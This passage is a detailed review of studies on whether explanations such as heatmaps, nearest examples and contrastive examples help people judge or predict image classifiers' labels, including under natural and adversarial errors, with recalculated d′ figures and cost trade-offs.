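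This is because most labels in the full collection are correct. In 71 percent of the photographs, the classifier is both right and highly confident. People accepted 97.5 percent of those labels when shown examples but only 86.7 percent when shown only the classifier's confidence, a difference that contributes 7.7 points to overall accuracy. An aid that encourages acceptance therefore does well as long as errors are rare, but an attacker makes them common and can choose which pictures to alter.

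### Why the nearest examples can mislead

Choosing the nearest images hides the difference between two classes if the classes overlap. Suppose we could describe a dog's build with one number, and that huskies average 0, malamutes average 2, and both breeds have a standard deviation of 1. A husky with a build of 0.5 is 1.5 units from the average malamute. But among 100 malamutes, about three will be within 0.12 units of that husky, and the system shows those three, so the reviewer sees a near-perfect match.

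If the wrong class averages 10 instead of 2, the nearest of 100 images will typically still be about 7 units away, so even the best match looks wrong. Very close matches are rarer among real photographs because they differ in many ways at once. Even so, *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of bird photographs, describes the nearest examples as often "deceivingly similar" to the input.

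The results for unaltered photographs in the 2021 study fit this account. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen grouped the classifier's errors by its confidence in the wrong label. The table shows the share of errors people caught in each group.

| Confidence in the wrong label | ImageNet, no examples | ImageNet, examples | Dogs, no examples | Dogs, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 30%) | 78.6% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
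| Medium (40–60%) | 59.2% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
| High (80% or more) | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

On ImageNet, nearly all the benefit came from errors the classifier made with low confidence. In those cases, even the nearest images of the predicted class often looked plainly different from the input. For instance, the classifier labeled one photograph of an African chameleon "walking stick", and the examples showed stick insects. On dog images, people caught a smaller share of errors with examples than without them, at every level of classifier confidence.

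Some of the ImageNet results in the middle row are a poor measure of people's judgement. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that about 63 percent of the medium-confidence photographs misjudged by people who were shown examples had debatable ImageNet labels. One photograph showed a spider prominently in a web but was labelled "spider web". But other mistakes involved true near misses, such as the Cardigan and Pembroke breeds of corgi.

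Examples also helped people accept correct ImageNet labels that the classifier had given low confidence. People accepted 83.9 percent of these labels with examples and 75.5 percent without. In one photograph of a partly hidden group of African hunting dogs, close-ups in the examples let people confirm the label. Acceptance showed no such gain on the dog images, at 60.4 percent with examples and 64.4 percent without.

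Participants who said before a trial that they already knew the predicted breed judged dog photographs about as accurately as those who said they didn't. With confidence alone, those who said they knew the breed were correct on 61.9 percent of the photographs, against 61.6 percent for those who didn't. With examples, the figures were 56.4 and 57.8 percent. Evidently, people can have seen or heard of a breed without knowing how it differs from its nearest relatives.

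### Machine-learning experts and automatic scores

Lay people may not know how to use such aids, so Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the ImageNet test with 11 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used Grad-CAM, six used examples, and each person judged 30 images.

| Aid | Unaltered images | Attacked images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.3% (70 of 104) | 69.6% (32 of 46) | 68.0% |
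| Three examples | 78.4% (91 of 116) | 73.4% (47 of 64) | 76.7% |

Examples had a large advantage on unaltered images, but on attacked images the advantage was less than 4 points and was based on only 110 judgements. The researchers chose experts who knew the relevant kind of aid well, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also had no group that saw confidence alone, and it included no test on dogs. Still, experts with examples scored about the same as lay participants with examples, who got 76.1 percent right, so knowing how the system finds similar images apparently adds little to looking at them.

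Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also examined whether the automatic scores that developers use to compare heatmaps predict how much the heatmaps help people. These scores measure how well a heatmap locates the object. One score, intersection over union, is the area shared by the highlighted region and a hand-drawn box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. A second score counts a heatmap as correct if this fraction exceeds one half. A third, the pointing game, checks whether the heatmap's strongest point falls on the object.

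The researchers compared these scores with people's accuracy on 150 correctly labelled, unaltered photographs from each collection. The correlations were weak for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, between 0.15 and 0.22, and ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed most of the object.

The correlations are low partly because only about two people in each group judged each photograph. That made the accuracy figure for each photograph very rough, and such noise weakens any correlation. The comparison also left out wrong labels, so it can't show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch errors. There is good reason to doubt that they would, because a heatmap can locate a husky perfectly, and get full marks on all three scores, without helping the reviewer decide whether the dog is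 a malamute.

### Marking the parts that match

A reviewer who sees a husky beside three malamutes has to work out which features to compare. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that mark matching parts in the photograph and the examples. One of these, CHM-Corr, works as follows:

1. It finds the 50 training images whose internal features are most similar to those of the whole photograph.
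2. It divides the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and uses a separate network to find the corresponding patch in each training image. A patch with a beak should lead to another beak.
3. It ignores patches that contribute little to the overall resemblance, and scores each training image by its five most similar pairs of patches.
4. It ranks the 50 images again by this score and outputs the most common class among the top 20. Its confidence is the share of the 20 that belong to that class.
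5. It shows up to five of the highest-ranked images from that class, with boxes around the five matching pairs.

A second classifier, EMD-Corr, chooses the pairs by treating the two pictures as piles of earth and finding the way to turn one pile into the other with the least work. Both classifiers use the examples to reach their labels, whereas the system in the 2021 study found its examples afterwards, so they had no influence on the label.

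Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested these aids on 354 people with ImageNet photographs and 355 with photographs of 200 bird species. None of the photographs was adversarial. Each person judged 30 labels, and half of the labels in the test set were wrong. Each collection had six groups of about 60 people. One group saw only the label and confidence from an ordinary ResNet-50. Another saw plain examples from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes the most common class among the 20 training images most similar to the photograph. The other four groups used CHM-Corr or EMD-Corr, with the boxes either visible or hidden.

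As in the earlier study, everyone saw sample images of the predicted class before each trial, six for birds. The table shows the results for birds. Because half the labels were wrong, the two rejection rates follow from each group's accuracy and overall rejection rate. For example, the error-catching rate is accuracy plus the overall rejection rate, minus 50 percentage points.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | d′ |
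|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 65.5% | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 |
| Plain nearest examples | 64.8% | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 64.1% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr, boxes visible | 67.6% | 50.3% | 15.1% | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 65.7% | 38.8% | 7.3% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr, boxes visible | 69.7% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 |

People shown plain examples caught the fewest errors, as they had with dogs. They accepted 66.8 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 58.8 percent for people shown only confidence scores. *PCNN* reports the first figure as 81.5 percent, but that is the share of all labels they accepted, right or wrong.

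Yet people with plain examples had the highest d′, because they almost never rejected a correct label. This doesn't prove that the examples improved their judgement. Each classifier makes its own errors, so the groups saw different photographs, and some sets may have been easier.

The fairest comparison is between visible and hidden boxes, because the classifier and its examples stay the same. With CHM-Corr, the boxes raised the error-catching rate by almost 15 points but roughly doubled the false-rejection rate, and d′ stayed at 1.17. With EMD-Corr, d′ went from 1.09 to 1.04. Correct decisions rose significantly with both classifiers, but on these figures the boxes made people more willing to reject labels without making them better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones.

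The gain in correct decisions also depends on half of the labels being wrong. CHM-Corr is right on about 83 percent of the full set of bird test photographs. If people rejected labels at the same rates on that set, they would decide correctly about 84 percent of the time with hidden boxes and 81 percent with visible ones. Accepting every label would be correct 83 percent of the time.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest two reasons why people rejected more labels. One is that their systems choose more varied examples than a plain nearest-neighbour search, so people are more likely to notice a mismatch. In one case, a photograph of a *Sayornis*, a kind of flycatcher, had the label "Olive-sided Flycatcher". All four people who saw the nearest-neighbour examples accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's examples and boxes rejected it. But greater variety can't explain the effect of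 the boxes, because hiding the boxes didn't change the examples.

Their other suggestion is that people doubted the classifier because some boxes fell on the background. This fits the unchanged d′ better. The same thing seems to have happened with the salient-object map in the 2021 study, where people rejected labels because the explanation looked poor.

The boxes seem to have helped little with the hardest lookalikes. Among photographs that fewer than a quarter of people judged correctly, the same five pairs of species caused the most missed errors with and without CHM-Corr's boxes. For a great grey shrike labelled "Loggerhead Shrike", 19 people accepted the label without boxes and 20 with them. For a California gull labelled "Western Gull", 15 people in each group accepted it. CHM-Corr picks the five pairs of patches that are most alike, so its boxes draw attention to what two species share,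 while a reviewer needs to see where they differ to find an error.

### A different result on ImageNet

In the 2022 study, examples didn't help on ImageNet either. People with confidence alone made 81.6 percent correct decisions, the highest of any group, and caught 71.1 percent of errors. People with plain examples had the lowest accuracy, at 75.8 percent, and caught 56.2 percent of errors. Sensitivity (d′) differed much less, at 1.96 for confidence alone and 1.84 for plain examples. For CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, it was between 1.87 and 2.03. Showing the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy.

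The studies differ in where the errors came from, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2021 one. A nearest-neighbour classifier goes wrong when most of the training images that resemble the photograph belong to another class, so the examples look convincing even when the label is wrong. The ResNet-34 in the 2021 study didn't assign labels by comparing examples, so a wrong label could come with images that looked quite unlike the photograph. The same could happen with an attacked image.

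Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that the different sets of photographs may also account for part of the contrast. One photograph allows a more direct comparison, because ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr both labelled the tow truck in it "cab". Everyone who saw the label without nearest examples rejected it, whereas half of those who saw EMD-Corr's examples, with or without boxes, accepted it. A single photograph is weak evidence, but it shows that examples can make people accept an error about a familiar object.

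Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also estimated the accuracy of letting the classifier decide the cases in which it was confident and leaving the rest to people. On ImageNet, this was between 1.3 and 2.5 points more accurate than the classifier alone. On birds, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points with plain examples to a gain of 0.8 with CHM-Corr and its boxes. If an attack gave the wrong label high confidence, the classifier would decide the case and no person would see the image.

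In *About my research*, Nguyen describes a 2024 experiment in which people's decisions were no more accurate with an interactive version of CHM-Corr than with fixed explanations. Users chose which parts of the bird the system should compare and watched whether its label changed. For a cardinal labelled "summer tanager", for instance, a user might first select the body and then add the beak. Both birds are red, but the cardinal has a much thicker beak.

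## Do examples of both classes help people foresee a model's mistake?

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, showed people examples of both the predicted class and a competing class, and compared this aid with heatmaps. Participants predicted the model's label rather than judging it. The photographs were a mix of ordinary images and natural adversarial images, none of them altered by an attack.

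### The experiment

The study had 160 participants in four groups of 40. One group had no aid, one saw heatmaps, one saw four example images, and one saw both. In each of 89 trials, participants looked at a photograph and chose which of two labels a ResNet-50 classifier had given it.

For each of 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers picked an ordinary photograph that the model labelled correctly, an ordinary one that it mislabelled, and a natural adversarial image. When the model was wrong, the two options were its label and the true class. For example, it labelled an ordinary photograph of an accordion "vacuum" and a natural adversarial one "breastplate". When the model was right, the options were its label and the class it most often confused with that label.

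The four examples included two from each option, so whenever the model was wrong, participants saw examples of the true class. A system in real use couldn't guarantee this, because it has no access to the true class.

To make a heatmap, a program covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks, each hiding some areas. It then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network still scored its label highly. The heatmap therefore always explained the label that participants were trying to guess.

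### How Bayesian teaching chose the examples

Folke and colleagues chose the examples by *Bayesian teaching*, which treats an explanation as a lesson. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper on the method, divides it into four parts: the conclusion to convey, the explanation, a model of the learner, and a model of the teacher. Here the conclusion was the ResNet-50's label, whether right or wrong, and the explanation was a set of four photographs. The learner was a simulation, and the teacher was a program that searched for a set that would lead the learner to the model's label:

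1. Pick two random training photographs from each of the two classes.
2. Set up the learner, a copy of the ResNet-50 with a new last layer that chooses between only those two classes. This layer has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, and the range starts around the weights that the original network had learned for the two classes.
3. Train the last layer on the four photographs, which changes the range.
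4. Give the learner the photograph that participants will see, and average its answer over 100 sets of weights drawn from the range.
5. Keep the four photographs if the learner gives the model's label a probability above 0.8. Otherwise, try another set, up to a total of 200.

The average in step 4 is

P(label | examples, photograph) ≈ (1/100) Σ P(label | photograph, W_m)

where W_m is one draw of the weights. In its pure form, Bayesian teaching picks each set with a probability proportional to this number, but the researchers simply took the first set that passed the threshold. For one ordinary error, none of the 200 sets passed, which is why there were 89 trials and not 90.

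When the model is wrong, this procedure looks for examples that make the wrong label convincing. Among the invented dogs, whose build averages 0 for huskies and 2 for malamutes, the model might label a husky with a build of 0.5 "malamute". A simple learner might compare the dog with the average of two examples from each breed. If the malamutes measure 0.8 and 1.2 and the huskies −0.6 and −1.0, the dog is closer to the malamutes, so the learner also labels it a malamute. With typical members of both breeds, the learner would label it a husky. The first set of examples correctly conveys the model's label, but it would mislead a reviewer trying to identify the dog's breed.

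The selection may have made little difference. The learner shares the ResNet-50's internal features and starts from its weights, so it may be biased towards the same error before it is given any examples. In Yang and colleagues' earlier study of 631 people and ordinary ImageNet photographs, sets of examples that worked better on a similar simulated learner also worked better on people when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the learner's response did not predict people's accuracy.

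### The results as percentages

Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which add up to the log-odds of a correct prediction. For natural adversarial images, the starting value is −1.06. Heatmaps add 1.01 and examples add 0.46, but people who saw both gained less than the sum, so the regression subtracts 0.53 for that group. Their log-odds are

−1.06 + 1.01 + 0.46 − 0.53 = −0.12

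and the probability of a correct prediction is 1 / (1 + e^0.12), or about 47 percent. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Aid | Natural adversarial images | Ordinary errors | Correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Heatmaps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

These percentages describe a typical participant and a typical class, so they may differ somewhat from the raw averages.

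Someone guessing between two labels would predict about half of the model's errors. Without an aid, people predicted far fewer, probably because they assumed the model would choose the same label they would (belief projection). With heatmaps, they predicted about half of the errors on natural adversarial images. They weren't simply guessing, since they still predicted the model's label on 95 percent of the images it classified correctly.

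Every aid also made people wrongly expect errors more often. People without an aid expected an error on about 3 percent of the correctly labelled images. The figure was 5 percent with heatmaps alone and 12 percent with examples, with or without heatmaps.

The improvement on natural adversarial images was just over twice as large for heatmaps alone as for examples alone, with coefficients of 1.01 and 0.46 and gains of 23 and 10 percentage points. Folke and colleagues describe it as about four times larger. Averaging each aid's effect with and without the other aid does give a ratio of about four (0.745 for heatmaps and 0.195 for examples), but the smaller ratio is the relevant one for a designer choosing a single aid.

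### Better predictions or more suspicion?

We can calculate d′ for this task too by counting "the model will get this wrong" as a rejection. Here, d′ measures how well people's predictions distinguished the model's errors from its correct labels.

| Aid | d′, natural adversarial images | d′, ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Heatmaps | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Examples | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.1 | 0.9 |

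Examples helped people foresee more errors, but they also caused so many false alarms that people were worse at telling errors from correct labels than with no aid. Judging by the regression's standard errors, this loss is probably not due to chance, though the gain from heatmaps could be.

People reached a d′ of 1.3 without any aid, but they could have done so without understanding the model. When the model was wrong, one of the two options was a label it had chosen because of something in the picture, so people may sometimes have picked that label because they were unsure themselves what the picture showed.

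Yang and colleagues' results suggest more clearly that the aids made people more suspicious of the model. People who saw both heatmaps and selected examples foresaw 44.0 percent of the errors, compared with 32.5 percent without aids, but their accuracy on correct labels was lower, at 78.9 percent compared with 85.3. These figures give a d′, a measure of how well people told errors from correct labels, of 0.65 with the aids and 0.59 without them, so most of the change came from people expecting errors more often.

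Two thirds of the photographs in the 2021 experiment on natural adversarial images had wrong labels, which favours any aid that makes people more suspicious. A ResNet-50 labels about 76 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, so someone who always expected it to be right would score about 76 percent on them. At that accuracy, the experiment's percentages for ordinary photographs imply that people would correctly predict 81 percent of labels with no aid, 82 percent with heatmaps, 75 percent with examples and 76 percent with both.

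### How a heatmap can reveal an unexpected label

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), Yang, Folke and Shafto, members of the same group, repeated the experiment with the same 89 photographs but tested only heatmaps. They registered their predictions in advance and compared 46 people who saw heatmaps with 41 who didn't. Heatmaps raised the share of errors that people foresaw by about 14 percentage points and slightly lowered their accuracy on correct labels. The effect varied widely between images, and 33 of the 89 heatmaps made people's predictions worse.

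The researchers also proposed an explanation of how people read a heatmap. In their theory, people compare it with the region that they themselves would mark for each label, then favour the label whose region matches better. For two labels A and B, this gives

odds of predicting A = (odds without a heatmap) × e^(λ(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B measure how closely the heatmap matches the region for each label, and λ measures how strongly people respond to the match. To estimate those regions, the researchers had other participants draw them on the photographs.

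Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 percent of people would predict "breastplate" for the accordion without a heatmap, or odds of 0.35. Suppose also that the heatmap's similarity is 0.8 to the region people would mark for a breastplate and 0.4 to the region they would mark for an accordion, and that λ is 3. The heatmap then raises the odds by a factor of 3.3 to about 1.17, so 54 percent of people would predict "breastplate".

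Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of that match arises because the theory starts from the answers people gave without heatmaps, but adding the comparison of regions significantly improved the predictions.

The theory implies that heatmaps will rarely help people foresee a near miss. Most people would mark the same dog for both "husky" and "malamute", so the two similarities would be equal. The odds would then be multiplied by e^0, or 1, so people would still expect the same label.

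It is less certain that heatmaps help more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors. They did help significantly more in the 2021 experiment, and Folke and colleagues suggested that the model attends to stranger features when it misclassifies a natural adversarial image. But in pilot work for the 2022 study, Yang and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of error and combined them.

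### How natural adversarial images differ from attacked ones

The natural adversarial images came from a collection called ImageNet-A. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. They discarded a photograph if either of two versions of the network labelled any of ten crops correctly, or gave the true class more than 15 percent probability. They then limited each pair of confused classes to 15 photographs and picked clear ones by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the first filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the collection. They estimate that the graduate students who worked on the collection could label about 90 percent of its images correctly.

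The error usually has a visible cause, as with other unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers relied too much on colour, texture and background, for example by associating snow with shovels or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) proposes that natural adversarial images typically contain a texture the model strongly associates with another class. Framing also contributes. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), enlarging each picture and keeping only its centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the collection from 0.09 to 14.58 percent.

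The 23-point gain from heatmaps on natural adversarial images is weak evidence that heatmaps would help with attacks. A heatmap can highlight a patch of snow or a misleading texture, but not a faint pattern spread over every pixel.

The two kinds of image also respond differently to defences. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to small alterations, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got only 1.68 percent of the natural adversarial images right, compared with 2.17 percent for an ordinary one. Changing the model can help much more. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.8 percent for a ResNet-50 and 38.4 percent for a version of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures. A fixed collection of photographs fools models less often as the models change, whereas an attacker with access to a new model can compute new alterations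 for it.

Folke and colleagues chose natural adversarial images partly because they thought artificial ones often look distorted and would therefore be easier for people. Strong attacks do make images look distorted, but the faint ones that Nanda and colleagues tested do not.

Hendrycks and colleagues also left many near misses out of the collection by choosing 200 classes for which a mix-up would be an egregious mistake. In their view, labelling a Persian cat "candle" reveals more about a classifier's faults than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. Some similar pairs remain, such as Persian cat and lynx, but many of the errors are as far off as the accordion labelled "breastplate". Participants in the 2021 experiment rarely had to puzzle over what the picture showed, but they had to work out how a model could produce such a different label.

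### Predicting a label and rejecting one

Folke and colleagues call the ability to predict misclassifications an "essential prerequisite" for effective human oversight. But a reviewer can reject the label "breastplate" on a photograph of an accordion without having predicted that the model would make this mistake.

Yang and colleagues found that when people didn't know the classes well, examples made them better at predicting the model's correct labels but worse at predicting its errors. This is probably because the examples taught them the classes, so they predicted the correct label even when the model was wrong. Knowing the classes would help a reviewer reject a wrong label, so examples may still be useful for review despite the poor results on the prediction task.

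A direct comparison of the two kinds of task supports this caution. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used non-adversarial photographs of meals and a simulated AI that predicted whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

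When 183 people predicted the AI's answer, they were right 64 percent of the time, whether the explanation showed example meals or listed ingredients. Another 65 people saw the AI's answer and then made their own decision. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63 percent of the time with example meals and 48 percent with ingredient lists. When it was right, they rejected its answer 22 percent of the time with example meals and 19 percent with lists, so d′ was about 1.1 and 0.8, respectively. The prediction task had not shown this difference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can ignore it when making their own decision.

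*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is the closest that the group behind Bayesian teaching came to a judging task. Seven radiology residents and a medical student reviewed an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays that had not been adversarially altered. For each diagnosis, they decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They always had heatmaps, and in half of the trials they also had four example X-rays, chosen to show both kinds of correct diagnosis and both kinds of error.

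The participants certified 46 of 64 correct diagnoses and 25 of 64 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Adding examples made no reliable difference, although eight people are too few to rule out a modest one. Every group had heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped. Participants said they certified 16 of the 25 wrong diagnoses because they agreed with them.

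## Do examples of the competing classes help people reject a wrong label?

Pictures of malamutes alone can't show a reviewer that a dog labeled "malamute" looks more like a husky. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues used unaltered photographs of birds to test a display that also includes examples of the other likely classes. People using it rejected more than twice as many of the wrong labels, but also more than twice as many of the correct ones.

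### One picture from each likely class

The display is called *probable-class nearest neighbours*. A program builds it in three steps:

1. The classifier ranks all the classes for a photograph, and the program keeps the top five.
2. In each of those classes, the program finds the training image whose internal features are closest to the photograph's. For a ResNet-50, the features are 2,048 numbers, one for each feature map in the last convolutional layer, and closeness is the straight-line distance between the two lists.
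3. The reviewer sees the photograph, the predicted label and the five images.

In earlier judging studies, the nearest examples all came from the predicted class. For a husky labelled "malamute", the new display might instead show one malamute, one husky, one Eskimo dog and two other breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also used such images to correct the classifier automatically. They trained a second network, the comparator, to estimate whether two pictures show the same species. For each of the classifier's top ten classes, the system multiplies the classifier's probability by the comparator's score for the nearest image from that class, then ranks the classes again. In one case, the classifier gave a photograph of a lazuli bunting a probability of 57 percent for indigo bunting, 24 percent for blue grosbeak and 16 percent for lazuli bunting. The comparator scored the nearest images from these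 classes 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. The products are 0, 0.09 and 0.16, so the label became "lazuli bunting". This method raised accuracy on the full set of bird test photographs from 85.83 to 88.59 percent, but the gain on dogs was only half a percentage point.

The comparator needed training because similarity alone is an unreliable way to identify the class. When the system ignored the classifier's probabilities and chose the class whose nearest image had the most similar features, its accuracy on birds fell to 60.20 percent. A reviewer who picks whichever of the five birds looks most like the photograph may have the same problem.

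### The bird study

The participants were 60 lay volunteers from the researchers' institution, split into groups of 33 and 27. (The paper's appendix gives 35 and 25, but the number of recorded judgements fits the main text's figures.) One group saw five images of the predicted species, and the other saw one image of each of the system's top five predicted species. Each participant judged 30 photographs, drawn at random from 300 that the corrected system had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly.

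| Examples shown | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 22.28% | 9.01% | 54.55% | 0.58 |
| One from each of five classes | 49.31% | 20.22% | 64.58% | 0.82 |

Nguyen and colleagues believe their study was the first to find that such contrastive examples improve people's decisions. They argue that people who see only the predicted species don't realise how many others look like it. One photograph in the study was wrongly labelled "Caspian tern". Five pictures of Caspian terns seem to confirm that label, whereas a row of five different species lets the viewer see how similar the candidates are.

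The warning made people more suspicious, lowering the share of all labels they accepted from about 85 to 65 percent. They may also have become better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, since d′ was higher.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The ten-point gain in correct decisions slightly overstates the benefit because, by chance, 53 percent of the labels were wrong in the group with predicted-class examples, compared with 50 percent in the other. With an equal mix of right and wrong labels in both groups, the scores would have been 56.6 and 64.5 percent, a gain of about eight points.

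About half of that gain could have come from people rejecting more labels, without getting better at telling wrong labels from correct ones. If the people who saw predicted-class examples had adopted the other group's stricter criterion while their d′ stayed at 0.58, they would have caught about 45 percent of the errors and rejected about 24 percent of the correct labels. On an equal mix of correct and wrong labels, 60.4 percent of their decisions would have been correct, which accounts for almost four of the eight points. A stricter criterion helps here because this group accepted nearly every label in a test where half were wrong.

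The rest of the gain corresponds to the rise in d′ from 0.58 to 0.82, which is less certain than the changes in the two rejection rates. If we treat all 1,800 judgements as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.03 to 0.51. Judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the true interval is probably wider.

Calculating d′ from a group's overall rates adds further uncertainty. People differed widely in how readily they rejected labels, and the standard deviation of the error-catching rate was 15 percentage points in one group and 17 in the other. Pooling strict and lenient people usually makes d′ lower than it is for a typical individual. The formula also assumes that people's impressions vary as much for wrong labels as for correct ones. If they don't, a change of criterion can alter the calculated d′ even when people's ability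 to tell wrong labels from correct ones stays the same.

The design also makes the rise in false rejections hard to interpret. The contrastive group saw four extra species, but only one picture of the predicted species instead of five. Birds of a species can differ in pose, lighting, sex and age, so a single picture may look wrong even when the label is right. The comparator made this kind of mistake, rejecting pairs of the same species that differed in lighting or angle. Showing three images of the predicted species and one of each competing species might still warn people about the alternatives and make correct labels easier to confirm.

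The study also had no group without examples, so it can't show that contrastive examples are better than none. In the 2022 study by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, people who judged bird labels with the model's confidence and a few standard pictures of the species had a d′ of 1.05, higher than either group here. That doesn't mean they judged better, since the photographs and the classifier were different. The errors in the newer study were probably harder to spot, because the comparator had already corrected many of the easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the comparator wrongly matched two species, the pictures often looked very similar.

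### What happens when most labels are right

Half of the labels in the test set were wrong, but the system labeled 88.59 percent of the full set of bird photographs correctly. At that accuracy, about 114 of 1,000 typical photographs would have wrong labels. The table applies the study's rejection rates to these 1,000 photographs.

| Procedure | Errors caught | Correct labels rejected | Correct decisions |
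|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| Review with predicted-class examples | 25 | 80 | 83% |
| Review with contrastive examples | 56 | 179 | 76% |

The order is the reverse of the one in the experiment. With contrastive examples, people catch about 31 more errors than with predicted-class examples, but they wrongly reject about 99 more correct labels. Contrastive examples are the better choice only if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection. About the same ratio applies when comparing contrastive examples with no review.

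In many uses, a missed error is more than three times as bad as a needless rejection. If an expert rechecks every rejected label, a needless rejection takes a few minutes of the expert's time, whereas a missed error might lead someone to eat a poisonous mushroom. With contrastive examples, the expert would recheck about 235 of every 1,000 labels instead of 105. In either case, about 24 percent of the rechecked labels would be wrong, which is about twice the share in a random selection.

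The balance also depends on how common errors are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, contrastive examples do better than predicted-class examples only when more than about 29 percent of labels are wrong. Above about 61 percent, rejecting every label without looking would do even better. An attacker could easily push the error rate into or beyond this range. However, these thresholds are based on rejection rates for natural errors, and people might become stricter if they noticed that errors were common.

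Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of making people too doubtful, particularly in urgent, high-stakes decisions. A supervisor could test how much of the benefit comes from doubt by showing one group examples of only the predicted class and telling them that half of the labels are wrong. If that group caught as many wrong labels as the contrastive group and rejected no more correct ones, the pictures of other species would be unnecessary.

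### Does the true class stay among those shown?

Contrastive examples work best when they include the true class. For natural errors they usually do. Nguyen and colleagues report how often the true class was among the top-ranked ones for three ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers, before any correction by the comparator. From those figures we can calculate where the true class stood when the label was wrong:

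| Photographs | True class ranked second | True class in top five | True class in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51% | 82% | 90% |
| Cars | 63% | 88% | 94% |
| Dogs | 62% | 91% | 96% |

For about one bird error in six, none of the five pictures would show the right species. The reviewer might still reject the label because another wrong species looked like a better match. That is enough for the judging task, but not if the reviewer also has to name the right species.

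An attack can change the ranking much more than a natural error does. The 71 percent figure from Ozbulak and colleagues measures how often the attacked image's new label had been in the *unaltered* image's top five. The contrastive display depends on whether the original label is in the *attacked* image's top five, which the figure doesn't measure. For example, "malamute" may have ranked second for a husky before the attack, while "husky" ranks fortieth after it. The wrong label would count towards the 71 percent, but the display would contain no husky.

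After a weak attack, the true class usually stays near the top of the classifier's ranking. In *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank*, Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022) attacked the ImageNet classifier VGG19 with three untargeted and two targeted methods, and kept an average of about 550 successful examples for each method. The untargeted attacks mostly rearranged the classes already at the top, and often just swapped the first two. The true class was in the top five almost as often after the weaker attacks as with no attack.

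One of their photographs shows how the type of attack affects which classes a contrastive display would include. VGG19 originally gave the photograph 62 percent for toy poodle and 37 percent for miniature poodle. The fast gradient sign method changed this to 57 percent for miniature poodle and 43 percent for toy poodle, so a contrastive display would have shown both. A targeted attack changed the top label to "snowmobile", followed by Chesapeake Bay retriever, hyena, miniature poodle and jeep. Toy poodle fell to eleventh place and would have been missing from the display. That wouldn't matter much here, because people can reject "snowmobile" without seeing a picture of a toy poodle.

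A near-miss label is difficult to reject when the true class is not among those displayed. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an untargeted attack designed to replace all of the model's top-ranked labels with wrong ones, which would leave the true class out of the display. Ordinary attacks can have the same effect if they continue after the label has changed, as Mopuri and colleagues found with projected gradient descent.

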